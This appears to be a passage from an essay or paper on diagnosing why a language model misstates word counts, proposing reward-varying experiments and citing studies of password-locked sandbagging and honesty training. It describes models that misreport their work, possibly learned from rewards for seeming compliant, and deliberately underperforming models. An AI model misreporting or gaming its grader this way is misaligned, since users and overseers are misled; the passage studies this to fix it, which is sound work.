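**Varying the reward for compliance** is the best way to identify a habit, but the experimenter has to distinguish rewards in the prompt from rewards in training. To vary the reward in the prompt, the experimenter could compare the warning that the client will reject any length but 250 words with a version in which the client accepts 200 to 300 words and wants an accurate count. A model that misreports strategically should report 236 in the second version, but a fixed habit may continue in both.

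The experimenter can test whether training created the habit by training two copies of a small model on the same requests. For one copy, the grader gives credit when the stated length matches the target. For the other, a program gives credit when the stated length matches the true count, even if the text misses the target. If false claims increase only in the first copy, the reward caused the increase. The experimenter can then run the prompt test on that copy, since the reward could produce either a reflex or a misreport that depends on circumstances.

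The experimenter might also ask the model whether its claim was false. Ren and colleagues did this with GPT-4o after taking it out of the role that had put it under pressure, and its answers agreed with their labels in 83.6% of the cases they compared. But the experimenter would also need to ask about true claims, as a control. Wang and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems less well unless the prompt contained a password. When tested afterwards, the model called 77% of its incorrect solutions wrong, but also 40% of its correct ones. With equal numbers of each, only about two thirds of its admissions would be right (77/117).

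A model may also produce false claims for more than one reason, so the experimenter should classify each case individually. If 12 false claims remain across 90 working counts, having the model quote the result might remove seven, and asking separate questions might show that three others came from wrong comparisons. The last two would be the best candidates for a rewarded habit or a knowing misreport.

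### Whether the explanation matters to the user

Someone who pastes the summary into a form that requires exactly 250 words is misled, and the form rejects the text, whether the model repeated a phrase or knowingly changed the number. One could therefore measure only how often the claims are false, without considering what the model believes. Smith and colleagues themselves say that detecting false statements regardless of belief might be a promising practical approach, although it would no longer be a deception detector.

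This objection is right about the harm to the user, and the rate of false claims is enough to measure that harm. But a developer can't tell from that rate what to change.

A counter can fix miscounting, but it won't help if the model reads a count of 236 words and still claims 250. If the model overlooked the count or left an outdated claim in place, the system should require a check of the final claim against the log. If it compared the numbers wrongly, a program can compare them. If it learned to make false claims because training rewarded the appearance of compliance, training should instead reward accurate statements such as "This has 236 words, so it misses the target."

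There is some evidence that models can become more honest without learning new facts. Wang and colleagues trained models to answer honestly when prompts encouraged deception, using data unrelated to their tests. The average honesty rate across the tests rose from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. The training didn't supply the facts the models had been misstating, so the gain can't have come from learning them. The same approach might make a model less likely to misreport a length it knows, but it would not teach the model to count.

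For word counts, a developer could fix the problem for the user under all five explanations by having the program, instead of the model, write the number and the verdict. But the cause would remain, and the same model may report on things that no simple program can check, such as whether it read a whole document before summarizing it. If the model wrote 250 because it overlooked the program's result, a required check may be enough for those reports too. If it was willing to replace a number it knew, its other reports need independent evidence until the training has changed.
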